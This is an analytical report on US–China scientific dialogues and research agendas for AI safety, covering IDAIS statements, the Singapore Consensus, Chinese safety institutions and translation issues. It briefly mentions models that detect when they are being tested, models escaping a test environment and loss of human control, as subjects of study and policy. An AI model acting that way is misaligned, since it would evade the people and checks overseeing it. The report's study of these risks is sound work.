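By the London meeting, the scientists had dropped several of their larger demands. They asked governments to fund safety research but did not specify a share of any budget. They no longer asked for a general register of models, a new international body, or limits on market access for countries with weak rules. The demand to shut down every copy of a dangerous system had appeared only in the Oxford statement. In London they acknowledged that nobody can reverse an open-weight release, and proposed testing and delay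 beforehand.

They also dropped the term "red lines". This is odd because they reported that frontier systems could find and exploit flaws in every major operating system and browser, and carry out attacks that once took specialists weeks. That is close to the ability they had wanted to prohibit in Beijing. They did not say whether any system had crossed that red line or what should happen if one had, which makes the red line much less useful.

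The statements' emphasis moved from loss of control to misuse, though not steadily. The Oxford statement had already warned about terrorists, and the Beijing red lines covered weapons and cyberattacks. Concern about loss of control was greatest in the Shanghai statement, while the London statement mentioned it only briefly, as one of the broader risks ahead. "Existential" risk appears in the Oxford and Beijing statements but not in the Venice or London ones, and the London statement refers mostly to "societal-scale" harm.

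Events explain part of the change. In the month the scientists met in London, Anthropic restricted Mythos because of the dangers of releasing it widely, which made cyberattacks an obvious subject. Politics may also have contributed, since Washington and Beijing have found it easier to work together against criminals than to trust each other's promises of restraint. In their 2015 cyber agreement, both promised not to steal commercial secrets by hacking, but the United States later accused China of breaking that promise. Under the London proposals, neither government would have to give up its own AI-enabled cyberattacks. That omission makes the statement easier for both to accept, but it leaves out a large part of the danger, because states have the most capable hackers.

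### Who signs

The complaint that AI dialogues include too few engineers from leading companies applies to IDAIS too. IDAIS's *Bringing together senior scientists from around the world to mitigate extreme risks* lists 19 signatories for the Oxford statement, 24 for Beijing and just over 30 each for Venice and Shanghai. None of the Oxford signatories worked for a company that trains frontier models. The Beijing signatories included the chief executive of Zhipu AI and the head of research at ByteDance, both Chinese companies. Zhipu's chief scientist and the Anthropic researcher Sam Bowman signed in Venice. The Shanghai signatories included Bowman again, a co-founder of the Chinese start-up Stepfun, and Dan Hendrycks, an adviser to Elon Musk's xAI. Nobody from OpenAI, Google DeepMind or Meta signed any of these four statements.

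The signatories are also self-selected. The organisers choose whom to invite, and a scientist who finds talk of catastrophe far-fetched has little reason to attend. Five of the Venice signatories worked for the Safe AI Forum or FAR.AI, and another was president of the institute that hosted the meeting. *NeurIPS should lead scientific consensus on AI policy* (2025) defines scientific consensus as general agreement among the experts in a field, based on rigorous evidence accumulated over time. An agreement reached by a few dozen invited people over several days does not meet that standard, even if it turns out to be right.

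The organisers and their partners present distance from companies as a strength. Gardels argued that commercial and security pressures had put AI development in the hands of the "most ambitious and least cautious", and that only "disinterested scientists" who knew the technology from the inside could correct this. The Safe AI Forum refuses money from corporate labs, which fits this argument. Its participants have also taken their statements directly to company executives in Beijing and Shanghai. Chatham House's *Where scientists can move the needle on global AI safety collaboration* (2024) adds that scientists are more comfortable admitting uncertainty than politicians are, and can make safety discussions less political.

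This is a reasonable answer to the worry about conflicts of interest, though "disinterested" is too strong for a group that includes company founders. It does not address self-selection, because people can share a belief without sharing a financial interest. Academics also cannot promise that OpenAI or ByteDance will delay a release.

A wider agenda might not produce the same agreement. The Future Society's *Defining and Governing Unacceptable AI Risks Athens 2025 Report* (2026) discusses dangers including autonomous weapons, threats to human rights, manipulation and AI control of critical infrastructure. The organisers of the Athens meeting published red lines that had "gathered notable support", but warned that the participants had not fully agreed on them.

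## Agreeing across borders on technical safety research

The participants in Athens did not fully agree on which dangers from AI to rule out, but scientists find it easier to agree on what they need to study. Scientists who sign a statement of red lines are asking governments to forbid something, while those who sign a research agenda are saying only that its questions are open and important. A researcher in Beijing and one in California can both want a better test of whether a model could help someone make a dangerous virus, even if they disagree about who should run the test or what should happen to a model that fails it.

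Castro (2025), in *China US can compete and cooperate on AI*, argues that the two countries can do joint research, report incidents and test models for weaknesses without shared laws. The most prominent attempt at a shared agenda is the Singapore Consensus, which scientists from both countries helped write in 2025 and updated in 2026.

### How the Singapore Consensus came about

The first edition of *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (Song, Xue and colleagues, 2025) began as a draft by a planning committee of eight, including three of the four founders of IDAIS. The committee drew on the International AI Safety Report, a scientific assessment commissioned by governments, and on earlier research agendas from companies, universities and public bodies. They sent the draft to everyone attending a conference in Singapore, where more than 100 people from 11 countries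 discussed it on 26 April 2025. The organisers revised it several times in response to comments, aiming to keep the points of broad agreement.

The agenda has three parts:

- **Risk assessment** is about measuring how likely and how severe a harm is. It includes tests for dangerous abilities, more precise measurement, and secure ways for outside auditors to examine a model without being able to steal it.
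- **Development** is about building trustworthy systems. Researchers specify what a system should do, design it, and then check that it meets the specification.
- **Control** begins after a system is in use. It covers monitoring the system and intervening when something goes wrong, and also preparing society for the effects of AI.

Contributors took part as individuals, but the process was closer to Track 1.5 than to Track II. Two of the five writing coordinators came from Singapore's media and technology regulator, and officials from Britain, Japan, South Korea and the EU contributed.

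The organisers avoided some predictable arguments by leaving out research on AI policy and making "no claims whatsoever" that their definitions were better than anyone else's. The agenda's breadth also made it easy to support. Researchers could accept the whole list as long as it included their own field, because nobody had to divide a budget among the topics.

Parts of the agenda are still political, even though it leaves out policy research. For example, it includes work on technical "red lines", and a scientist who thinks governments should never set red lines has little reason to want that work. Such a scientist could still sign, because studying where red lines should go does not oblige anyone to set them.

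### What changed in 2026

In *Strengthening global AI Safety*, officials from Singapore's regulator called the first edition of the Singapore Consensus a "living document". The second edition, *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues, 2026), came out in July 2026 after a second meeting in May, and states that it is "not a policy document". The table compares the two editions, using the affiliations that contributors gave.

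| | 2025 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Countries represented | 11 | 13 |
| Committee members from Chinese institutions | 2 of 8 | 5 of 14 |
| Chinese research and policy bodies | Tsinghua, Shanghai AI Laboratory, Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence, Chinese Academy of Sciences, Concordia AI | Tsinghua, Shanghai AI Laboratory, Shanghai Qi Zhi Institute, Fudan, Zhejiang University, Concordia AI, China Academy of Information and Communications Technology (CAICT) |
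| Chinese companies | None | Alibaba, Ant Group, ByteDance, Huawei, RealAI |
| Large American AI companies | Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI, xAI | Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI |
| US federal agencies | None | None |

The main change to the agenda was a fourth part on societal resilience, which had previously been a topic within the part on control. The contributors moved it because growing numbers of accidents and cases of misuse had shown that prevention was not enough. The new part includes faster repair of software flaws, screening of DNA orders and shared reporting of incidents.

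They also gave more attention to open-weight models, which they estimated were 3 to 12 months behind the best closed ones, and to models that can tell when someone is testing them. Another new worry was that developers now use AI to supervise other AI, so people may struggle to check that supervision.

A companion report sets out ten principles for managing AI agents. One is "least privilege", meaning that an agent should have only the access its task requires. This is more specific than the Beijing red line on "unduly" seeking power. It is also advice on what developers should do now, so the report does more than list open questions.

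Chinese participation grew in the writing as well as on the committee, with one of the three lead writers coming from Concordia AI. The Chinese contributors also included people from CAICT, a think tank under China's industry ministry, who had direct access to that ministry. The American contributors came from companies, universities and non-profits. An attendee from Alibaba or OpenAI cannot commit the company to anything, and one employee's name on a list is weak evidence that the company agrees.

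### Which research rivals can share

Agreeing that a question matters is less risky than working on it together. *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* (Bucknall, Siddiqui and colleagues, 2025) calls the first "coordination", in which each side pursues a common goal separately, and the second "collaboration". By these definitions, the Singapore Consensus is mostly coordination, although contributors wrote its text together.

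The researchers identify four ways in which cooperation on safety could hurt a country:

- It could make AI more capable everywhere, including in dangerous ways.
- It could help a rival more than it helps the country itself.
- It could expose other sensitive information, such as weaknesses in power grids.
- It could give a partner the chance to do deliberate harm, for example by hiding a flaw in shared software.

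If two governments agreed to declare every AI training run above a certain size, each would need a way to verify how much computing power the other had used. They might also want a joint test of whether a model could carry out cyberattacks. The table shows how the four risks apply to each project.

| Risk | Verifying computing power | Testing for cyberattack ability |
|---|---|---|
| More capable AI everywhere | Small, because measuring a training run does not improve the model | Usually small, though developers may train models to score well on a difficult test |
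| Greater benefit to a rival | Small if inspectors only confirm what each side has declared | Larger, because methods for getting the best performance from a model in a test can also improve it in use |
| Exposure of other secrets | Inspectors could learn about a data centre's chips and security | A realistic test may require detailed knowledge of national infrastructure |
| Deliberate harm | A partner could hide a flaw that later lets it cheat | A partner could tamper with the test system or the model |

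The second row explains much of the difference. Researchers found that telling a language model to "think step by step" greatly improved its answers on many tasks. Testers use such instructions to find the limits of what a model can do, and some developers have built this instruction into their products. A country that shared its best testing methods might therefore help others improve their models.

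Bucknall and colleagues conclude that rivals can cooperate more easily on verification and shared protocols, such as a common definition of an AI incident, than on evaluations or shared infrastructure. They do not rule out the harder areas. In evaluations, rivals could work together on the general science of testing, such as how to tell whether a model has already seen the test questions in its training data, while each kept its cyber and weapons tests private. For verification, they suggest developing the tools in public and paying people who find flaws, which would make flaws harder to hide.

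The details of what is shared matter more than the subject, as a case from the early 1960s shows. The United States shared basic designs for locks that prevent unauthorised use of nuclear weapons, the kind of device Brennan sketched for Artsimovich over lunch. Bucknall and colleagues explain that the early locks were simple enough to describe without revealing anything important about the weapons.

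Siddiqui and colleagues, who compared American and Chinese documents, recommend leaving tests of dangerous capabilities to official talks and using Track II for newer approaches to safety. This makes sense because officials can decide which secrets to risk. But Asia Society finds that neither government has an institution with both the skill to test models and authority over national security, so the official route may be slow.

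Bucknall and colleagues assessed the four risks for each area but deliberately left out the benefits, and the safest research to share may also be the least useful. For example, Washington could not use a method for spotting leaked test questions to find out whether a Chinese model could attack a power grid. All 22 authors worked at Western institutions, and Chinese researchers might see more danger in verifying computing power, since the United States already restricts China's access to advanced chips and could use the same measurements to enforce those limits. IDAIS participants from both countries did endorse verification research at their Venice meeting, but in general terms.

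### An assessment that governments commissioned

The International AI Safety Report has an official mandate that the Singapore Consensus lacks. Governments asked for the report at the 2023 summit at Bletchley Park in Britain, and Bengio chairs it. In the second edition, from February 2026, Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) summarise the evidence on what general-purpose AI can do, what risks it poses and how to manage them, but do not recommend policies or set a research agenda.

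The International AI Safety Report has an advisory panel of experts nominated by more than 30 countries and international organisations. Britain's AI Security Institute provides most of the secretariat. The panel comments on the science in the drafts, but a government's nominee cannot veto a finding because the writers have full control of the text. Nobody signs the report on behalf of a government, and it does not necessarily represent the views of any one contributor. In an unofficial dialogue, by contrast, the organisers choose the participants, who must agree on a statement before signing it.

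China is on the published list of countries that nominated experts, but the United States is not, although both took part in the 2024 interim report. The industry reviewers include American companies, among them OpenAI and Anthropic, but no Chinese ones. The United States therefore takes part mainly through its companies and scientists, while China takes part through a government nominee and senior scientists such as Yao and Zhang.

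The report can still give unofficial talks a common starting point. A CISS article on the two countries' responsibility for AI risks uses the report to identify the dangers that most need attention. Participants who accept the same summary of the evidence can spend their time on how to respond.

### Joint papers

A shared agenda should eventually lead to joint work, which is easiest to count in published papers. Bucknall and colleagues tracked the foreign co-authors of American AI safety researchers. China overtook Britain as the most common partner country in 2017 and stayed ahead through 2022, the last year with complete data. Most American safety papers, however, had no foreign co-author.

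In *Still a drop in the bucket*, Georgetown University's Emerging Technology Observatory (ETO) found about 45,000 articles related to AI safety from 2018 to 2023. About 30 per cent had authors at American organisations and 12 per cent at Chinese ones, so at most about 12 per cent could have been joint US–China papers, and the true share was probably much lower. ETO used a very broad definition of safety and left out articles published only in Chinese.

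More exact figures exist for neighbouring fields. Knight's *An analysis of 5,290 AI research papers at NeurIPS*, written for WIRED, found that 141 of the papers at this leading AI conference, or 2.7 per cent, involved collaboration between American and Chinese labs. The year before, in 2024, 134 out of 4,497 did, or 3.0 per cent. These papers cover all of AI. In research on AI bias, *Whose fairness?* (2026) counts 389 papers with American authors, of which 13 (3.3 per cent) also had Chinese authors and 29 had British ones.

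A rate of around 3 per cent is therefore a reasonable guess for AI safety. The partnership between China and the United States may also have weakened. *Horizontal and Longitudinal Comparisons Among AI Subfields* (2026) links a fall in the international share of machine-learning papers between 2020 and 2024 to reduced collaboration between the two countries. None of these figures can show whether the Singapore Consensus made a difference, because the periods they cover ended before it or too soon after it.

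Some joint work is published as policy reports, which these counts miss. Yaqi Li's *AI Governance Research as the Proving Ground for U.S.–China Cooperation* (China Focus, 2026) cites two that Concordia AI produced with the Carnegie Endowment. The first, published in August 2024, covered international scientific assessments of AI risk. The second, published in March 2025 and also involving Oxford researchers, treated AI safety as a global public good. Li argues that cooperation on research grew while cooperation on policy collapsed. The reports and meetings support this claim for a small group of specialised organisations, but the co-authorship figures do not show the same growth among AI researchers generally.

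### Tests and money

Joint testing has gone further between allies than between rivals. American and British government institutes jointly tested OpenAI's o1 model before its release in 2024. Singapore included China in a regional exercise that tested models in Asian languages, but the other countries it named as participants were all Asian.

Chinese and American organisations otherwise mostly test models separately. In July 2026, Concordia AI launched a second version of its platform for monitoring frontier AI risks, according to its newsletter, *AI Safety in China*. The newsletter also reports that in March, Zhou Bowen, who heads the Shanghai AI Laboratory and sits on the Singapore committee, suggested to a new Chinese standards group that countries explore recognising each other's test results. Countries could do this without handing over their models, but each would need enough detail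 about the other's methods to trust the results. Bucknall and colleagues consider those details risky to share for cyber and weapons tests.

Neither edition of the Singapore Consensus commits anyone to fund the research it lists. Safety research has grown quickly anyway. *How much of ML research is about AI safety* classifies papers from three leading AI conferences and finds that safety's share was 0.3 per cent in 2019, 6.1 per cent in 2025 and 8.3 per cent in 2026. Most of the rise came too early for the Singapore Consensus to have caused it.

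Researchers cover the agenda unevenly. Of the 2,328 safety papers in the same count, 657 were about interpretability, the study of how models work internally, while 55 tested for dangerous capabilities and 53 dealt with monitoring. Open Philanthropy, the American funder that also recommended grants for IDAIS, was thanked in 120 papers, and the next philanthropic funder in only 10. A funder of that size could increase joint work more than another conference would by paying for projects that need a laboratory in each country. But American money might make some Chinese institutions reluctant to take part, so a foundation in a third country such as Singapore may be better placed to fund these projects.

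## Chinese scientists and institutions in the dialogues

A small group accounts for much of the senior Chinese participation in the AI dialogues. The Singapore AI Safety Institute's *Singapore Consensus 2026* lists five steering committee members from Chinese institutions: Andrew Yao, Zhang Ya-Qin, Xue Lan, Zhou Bowen and Brian Tse. Yao and Zhang also co-founded IDAIS. Yao, Xue and Zhou are among the leaders of the China AI Safety and Development Association (CnAISDA), which China presents as its counterpart to the British and American AI safety institutes. This overlap gives the talks continuity, but it also means that an opinion foreign scientists hear at several meetings may come from the same few people.

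### The main participants

Many of the details in the table come from *How Some of China's Top AI Thinkers Built Their Own AI Safety Institute* (Singer, Elmgren and Guest, 2025), which draws on dozens of interviews and hundreds of Chinese-language media and party documents.

| Person | Main position | Part in the dialogues | Link to the party-state |
|---|---|---|---|
| Andrew Yao | Dean of Tsinghua's College of AI | Co-founded IDAIS | Xi Jinping praised his scientific work in a public letter in 2024 |
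| Zhang Ya-Qin | Founding dean of Tsinghua's Institute for AI Industry Research | Co-founded IDAIS | Works at a state university |
| Zeng Yi | Professor at the Chinese Academy of Sciences | Sat on the advisory panel of the International AI Safety Report | Sits on a national committee on AI governance |
| Xue Lan | Head of Tsinghua's Institute for AI International Governance | Signed IDAIS statements | Advises the State Council, China's cabinet |
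| Fu Ying | Head of Tsinghua's CISS | CISS hosts the dialogue with Brookings | Former vice-minister of foreign affairs |
| Zhou Bowen | Director of the Shanghai AI Laboratory | Sits on the Singapore committee | Chairs a national AI standards group |
| Brian Tse | Chief executive of Concordia AI | Sits on the Singapore committee | Heads a social enterprise that works with state-backed laboratories |

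The scientists bring technical authority and know the industry. Yao's elite undergraduate class at Tsinghua has supplied people to some of China's leading AI start-ups. Xue and Fu know how to present ideas to officials. In 2021, two years before the first IDAIS meeting, a science ministry advisory body chaired by Xue published ethical norms calling for AI to remain under human control at all times.

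Two state-backed laboratories, the Shanghai AI Laboratory and the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence (BAAI), have hosted IDAIS meetings. In March 2025 the United States put BAAI on its Entity List, which bars American organisations from trading with it or transferring technology to it. AI Frontiers' *Is China Serious About AI Safety?* notes that the listing does not forbid non-commercial contact, but that the boundary is unclear on a technical subject like AI. A cautious American university might therefore avoid conversations with BAAI that are legal.

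Concordia AI mainly brings people together. Tse was an investment banker at J.P. Morgan before he turned to AI safety, according to SCAI's *Brian Tse* (2025). His colleague Kwan Yee Ng has managed Track II dialogues and contacts with the United Nations and written for the International AI Safety Report, according to the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *Kwan Yee Ng*. In July 2024 Concordia AI held a forum at Shanghai's World AI Conference, where Yoshua Bengio appeared alongside Zhang, Zhou and Zeng. Concordia also publishes an English newsletter on Chinese AI safety, so its choice of what to translate affects what many foreigners know about the subject.

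### Independence and access

The Communist Party's influence on Chinese scientists in the dialogues begins with university appointments. According to Singer and colleagues, Chinese university presidents are generally party officials, so their universities' research priorities stay in line with national goals. China Media Project's *How China Sees AI Safety* (2025) warns that the party wants AI to strengthen the country, which creates "serious constraints" on individual scientists and companies.

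Staff at Chinese public universities also generally need approval to travel abroad for work, and organisers of large international meetings in China normally need official consent. Outsiders rarely see the paperwork, so foreigners cannot yet check whether Chinese officials instruct participants or only allow them to attend. Historians studying Soviet delegations to Pugwash, by contrast, can read the party files.

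Chinese participants do not all take the same position in public. In a February 2025 article, Fu defended open-source models against Bengio's warnings, arguing that their openness makes problems easier to detect. This argument suited China, which has many of the leading developers of such models. But in April 2026 Yao and Zhang signed the IDAIS London statement, which stressed how little control a developer keeps over a model that anyone can download.

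Open criticism of Beijing is harder to find. Concordia AI's *China-US launch AI dialogue. Chinese experts are cautiously optimistic* (2026) summarises the views of three Chinese scholars and a state think tank. Some criticised American policy or the idea of an AI race, but none criticised a Chinese policy in these summaries. They may have been more candid in private.

The same ties give participants access. Chinese leaders often get technical advice and foreign ideas through academics, and Tsinghua has unusually good connections to those leaders and to universities abroad. According to AI Safety in China, Zhou's standards group has vice-chairs from the national cybersecurity response team, a think tank under the industry ministry and a research institute of the police ministry. If Zhou hears a useful testing proposal at a dialogue, he can take it directly to people who write Chinese standards.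 An independent critic could describe China's failings more freely but would be much less likely to get them corrected.

### How China's safety association came about

Singer and colleagues call the founders of CnAISDA "policy entrepreneurs", people who promote an idea for years and use political openings to get it adopted. Some Chinese scientists had worried about catastrophic risks from AI since at least the late 2010s. Their contacts abroad grew in 2023, when several signed a statement comparing the risk of extinction from AI with the risks of pandemics and nuclear war, and others attended the first IDAIS meeting. That November, the British government invited China to its AI summit at Bletchley Park, where Britain and the United States each announced an AI safety institute.

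The new institutes gave the Chinese scientists a model. At a BAAI conference in June 2024, the American physicist Max Tegmark brought up the institutes in a panel discussion, and several Chinese panellists liked the idea of a Chinese one. In July the party's Central Committee called for a system to supervise AI safety. It did not mention an institute, but some people took the decision as a sign that leaders might support one.

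Several groups then competed for the role. Organisations appeared in Beijing and Shanghai, as did websites purportedly representing a Chinese safety institute. Zeng had announced a "Chinese AI Safety Network" in June and later led a separate institute for the city of Beijing. In September he showed a slide at the United Nations that named a national research network, but there was no official announcement for months.

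The founders launched CnAISDA in February 2025 at a side event of the Paris AI summit. Vice Premier Zhang Guoqing was leading the Chinese government's delegation to the summit as Xi's special envoy, according to Geopolitechs' *Notes from the Paris AI Action Summit*. CnAISDA has eight founding members:

- Tsinghua University and Peking University
- the Institute of Automation of the Chinese Academy of Sciences, where Zeng works
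- the Shanghai AI Laboratory, BAAI and the Shanghai Qi Zhi Institute
- CAICT and the China Center for Information Industry Development, both under the industry ministry

The government avoided choosing a winner by forming a coalition. The last member on the list surprised Singer and colleagues because it does little work on AI and much more for industry, including military suppliers. They suggest it may be there to represent economic development or to provide administrative support. The association's name reflects the same balance, with "safety" before "development" in English and after it in Chinese.

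In a text presented at its launch, CnAISDA called for scientific agreement on red lines and for "early warning thresholds" for AI systems that might pose catastrophic or existential risks. Both ideas had appeared in IDAIS statements the year before. The Chinese version of the CnAISDA text asks for early warning but does not mention thresholds. Yao helped found both groups, so the similar wording is better evidence that he and his colleagues brought their ideas from IDAIS to CnAISDA than that they persuaded anyone new.

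### What the association does

Britain and the United States built their institutes inside government. Both institutes test advanced models for dangerous abilities in areas such as biology and hacking, and they do research as well as talk to other countries. In 2025 the British institute had a budget of about £50 million a year and more than 100 full-time staff. The US Commerce Department renamed the American one the Center for AI Standards and Innovation in June 2025 but kept many of its functions.

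CnAISDA mainly represents China abroad and advises the Chinese government. Its listed address and telephone number are at Tsinghua. As of October 2025 it had no staff or budget of its own and no Chinese-language website, according to AI Frontiers, although an official from China's state planning commission had confirmed that it had government backing. The lack of a Chinese-language website suggests that CnAISDA does not expect to supervise Chinese companies, since it would need one to do so.

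Its best-documented activities are meetings. In July 2025 it hosted the first plenary session on AI safety at the World AI Conference, according to Concordia AI. A year later it held a closed-door evening session there for more than 70 people, including foreign delegates and embassy science officials, according to Tsinghua University's *Closed-Door Evening Dialogue on "Frontier AI Safety and Critical Infrastructure"* (2026). Yao told them that advanced AI carried three main risks: misuse, loss of control during long tasks, and the erosion of people's ability to think. Participants discussed how countries might recognise each other's safety standards.

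A session like this can help a foreign institute learn whom to contact, but it does not provide a partner that can order a Chinese company to submit a model for testing. In *Reporting Back from WAIC 2026*, by Graylin, Triolo and colleagues, Paul Triolo, an American analyst of Chinese technology, argues that foreigners were wrong to look for a single Chinese institute. China often divides the governance of an important technology among several organisations, and he thinks its AI safety bodies are becoming more specialised in the same way. His view is more recent than the AI Frontiers assessment and takes better account of what the member institutions do. But he finds little public evidence that the most capable of them, the Shanghai AI Laboratory, has legal authority to demand models from companies before release.

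### Technical work on dangerous models

Chinese participants can contribute more to these talks now that their institutions test models for the dangers under discussion. The Shanghai AI Laboratory trains large models, so its staff know how to examine a model's internals. It also runs OpenCompass, which compares models on hundreds of tests.

The risk framework that the laboratory published with Concordia AI in July 2025 follows what its researchers call the "AI-45° Law". If capability is on one axis of a graph and safety on the other, progress should follow a line at 45 degrees, so that neither gets far ahead of the other. Chen, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice*, applied the framework to seven kinds of risk and sorted models into three zones:

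- **Green:** developers can release the model and keep monitoring it.
- **Yellow:** the model has passed an early-warning level and needs stronger safeguards and a controlled release.
- **Red:** the model has crossed a red line, and developers should suspend its development or release.

None of the models the researchers tested had crossed a red line. Their tests used Inspect, software developed by the British institute, which makes the methods easier for foreigners to check. *Trump and Xi Should Tackle a Previously Impossible AI Conversation* (Singer, 2026) reports that Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, said the results were similar to his own company's. In February 2026 the laboratory published an updated analysis, also titled *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2026), which covers five areas of risk and ways to reduce them.

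Concordia AI has had more worrying results from its own monitoring in 2026. In its first-quarter report, it found that safeguards against misuse were improving but safety against loss of control had stagnated. In August it reported that its risk indices had risen severalfold and that several models had crossed a key threshold. Its willingness to publicise these findings suggests that it is not only trying to reassure foreigners.

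Triolo describes a rough division of labour in which groups in Shanghai build testing infrastructure while groups in Beijing work out which risks to test for and why. Zeng's institute has developed tests for catastrophic risks and for AI agents acting on their own. Xue's institute works on international standards and on a scale for rating how well an organisation manages safety.

These testers have weaknesses. The Shanghai AI Laboratory develops models, does commercial work and receives state support, so it may have several conflicts of interest when it judges a competitor. CAICT assessed 15 models in 2025 but published most of the results without naming the models, according to ChinAI's *CAICT launches 2026 AI Safety Evaluations*. A foreign government could not use anonymous results to decide whether a particular Chinese model was safe.

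Some Chinese tests also serve political control. Singer and colleagues found that CnAISDA's members test for answers that might harm China's image as well as for advice on making dangerous chemicals. Human Rights in China's *Digital Rights Report July 2026* (2026) cites a study showing that China's technical standards for generative AI increasingly include political requirements. Foreign partners who want to recognise Chinese test results therefore need to know which tests produced them.

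### What Chinese participants say they want

In May 2026, shortly before Presidents Trump and Xi met in Beijing, Xiao Qian of CISS wrote that talk of an "AI race" increases mistrust and gives developers the wrong incentives. She considered a broad US–China agreement unrealistic and preferred narrow projects, such as exchanges on safety testing, parallel exercises and a way to communicate about AI incidents. She also feared that a government could mistake a malfunctioning AI system for a deliberate attack. Her colleague Sun Chenghao wanted to bring other nuclear powers into the 2024 agreement between Xi and then-President Joe Biden that humans should control nuclear weapons, and to work out detailed rules.

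Cai Cuihong of Fudan University said that the exchange had to be reciprocal and that China would not accept "being folded passively into" rules that the United States had written alone. She also warned that governments could use AI security as an excuse to restrict open-source software and scientific exchange, and she wanted poorer countries to have a say.

Chinese experts, including participants in the dialogues, often distrust American motives. Alvin Wang Graylin, a technology specialist at Asia Society who spoke to people at the 2026 Shanghai conference, found that many were willing to cooperate but doubted that the United States would keep an agreement. Their most frequent request was for Washington to remove Chinese firms from its sanctions and export-control lists. Several argued that if Americans really cared about safety, they would let Chinese laboratories have more computing power,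 because developers short of it are more likely to test inadequately.

The argument has some force, since thorough testing uses a lot of computing power. But a laboratory that received more chips could use all of them to train a stronger model, and nothing in the proposal would prevent this. Singer rejects any exchange of "chips for safety" and recalls that the Chinese delegation at the official talks in 2024 consisted of foreign policy experts who wanted the United States to lift its export controls. Americans who remember those talks may suspect that any Chinese appeal for cooperation has the same aim.

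### Concern, status or diplomacy

The strongest evidence of sincere concern comes from a few individuals, particularly from what they said before top leaders endorsed the subject. Zeng told the UN Security Council in July 2023 that AI might cause human extinction, and the same year signed an open letter calling for a pause in training the most powerful systems. In early July 2024, Yao told an audience in Shanghai that "if we don't do anything, we are going to be eliminated". The Central Committee called for AI safety supervision later that month. Similar warnings have carried less political risk since Xi himself spoke about loss of control in July 2026, so they are weaker evidence of what the speaker believes.

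*Promising Signals on AI Governance from China* (2026), published by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), collects many such statements by scientists and officials. MIRI campaigns for international limits on AI, so it has a reason to present China as willing to agree to them. The quotations show that influential people in China have warned of the danger, but not how many of their colleagues agree.

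The Chinese scientists at the dialogues are a minority at home in their concern about catastrophic AI risk, as some of their Western colleagues are. Graylin found that leading Chinese developers generally treat safety as a matter of following government rules, and that loss of control is largely absent from their priorities. Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #24* describes a report in which a major state-affiliated think tank accepted that people could lose control of very advanced AI, but gave the problem medium-to-low priority because it seemed unlikely soon. The Straits Times' *The surprising reasons China is sceptical of AI safety calls* (2026) reports that many people in China find warnings of an AI catastrophe remote and distinctly Western.

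The pursuit of status explains the creation of the association, CnAISDA, better than it explains the scientists' motives. Other countries had left China out of the international network of safety institutes when the network began, and DigiChina's *What do we know about China's new AI safety institute?* (2025) interprets CnAISDA as an attempt to gain a place in international discussions. Chinese institutions also competed for the role, which suggests they expected it to bring prestige. Singer and colleagues think the government backed CnAISDA largely to take part in global discussions, while CnAISDA's founders were genuinely worried about catastrophe.

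CnAISDA also openly serves state diplomacy. Tsinghua University describes it as "representing China", and its founding text puts the United Nations at the center of AI governance, as Beijing prefers. State policy limits what its members can publicly support. *Is China Having an AI Safety Debate?* (Lee, 2026) reports that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed a coordinated slowdown in AI development in September 2026, and that China's foreign ministry dismissed the idea as "fearmongering". Zeng signed a call for a pause in 2023, but a Chinese scientist who signed another one now would be publicly contradicting the ministry.

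These motives can coexist. A scientist may fear a catastrophe, a university may want the prestige of hosting the talks, and a ministry may want China to look responsible. The difference will matter most to a foreign partner when safety requires a sacrifice, for example if the Shanghai AI Laboratory finds that a leading Chinese model has crossed a red line just before its release. The laboratory's own framework would require it to recommend suspending the model, and the government would have to decide whether to make the company comply.

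## Terms that change meaning between English and Chinese

Chinese and American scientists can sign the same statement and mean different things by it. The word *anquan* (安全) causes the most confusion because it covers both "safety" and "security". A Chinese text on AI *anquan* may therefore be about accidents, cyber defence or political stability.

### One word for safety and security

*AI Safety Is Becoming AI Security* (Center for AI Policy, 2025) explains that English speakers generally use "safety" for protection from harm of any kind, including accidents, and "security" for protection from an attacker. A Chinese writer can use *anquan* both for keeping a model under human control (safety) and for stopping thieves from copying it (security). According to Sixth Tone, a Shanghai news site, the word also covers "content security", or control over what a model tells its users.

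In China, content security includes politics, and one technical standard for generative AI put tests for bias, privacy violations and politically forbidden answers under the same heading, *anquan*. An early draft also mentioned long-term dangers such as AI deception and help with biological weapons, but the first draft of a more authoritative national standard omitted these dangers. China Media Project cites standards that the internet regulator released in March 2025 as evidence that some of what the Chinese state calls AI safety would look unsafe in a freer society.

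Because *anquan* means both "safety" and "security", even simple news is hard to report in Chinese. In February 2025 Britain's AI Safety Institute became the AI Security Institute. When Xiao Qian mentions this in a CISS collection of March 2026, she writes in Chinese that Britain renamed the AI *anquan* institute the AI *anquan* institute, and only the English name in brackets shows what changed. Elsewhere in the essay she translates "AI security" as *anquanhua* (安全化), the scholarly term for turning an issue into a security matter. This distinguishes "security" from "safety" but adds a criticism that the British name does not contain.

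Suppose the United States and China promise to report serious "AI safety incidents" to each other, and the Chinese text uses *anquan*, which can mean either "safety" or "security". The Americans expect reports of models that escape from a test environment. Chinese officials could instead report stolen model weights, or a chatbot that spread banned political claims, and still comply with the Chinese text. Negotiators can prevent this by listing the kinds of incident they mean.

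### Controllable systems and loss of control

*Kekong* (可控) means "controllable". Rebecca Arcesati of the Mercator Institute for China Studies writes in DigiChina's *Forum* that "control" in Chinese AI policy can refer to political control, cybersecurity or a preference for domestic technology. A "controllable" chip may simply be one whose supply no foreign government can cut off. The American experts in the Brookings–Tsinghua dialogue use the word more narrowly. Brookings' *Glossary of artificial intelligence terms* (2024) defines controllability as the ability to understand, regulate and manage an AI system's decision-making and output.

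Chinese writers have no settled definition of *shikong* (失控), "loss of control", for AI, as Li Qiang, a specialist in military law, points out in Tsinghua CISS's *Glossary Research on Artificial Intelligence Risks (Part II)* (2025). Li proposes that the term apply when either the system fails to operate in line with the objectives people intended or people cannot effectively oversee it and intervene. The American glossary has only something like the second condition, that people are unable to "direct or oversee" the system.

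The two definitions classify ordinary faults differently. If a delivery drone keeps flying to the wrong address but its operator can ground it at any time, this is a loss of control under Li's first alternative and a malfunction under the American definition.

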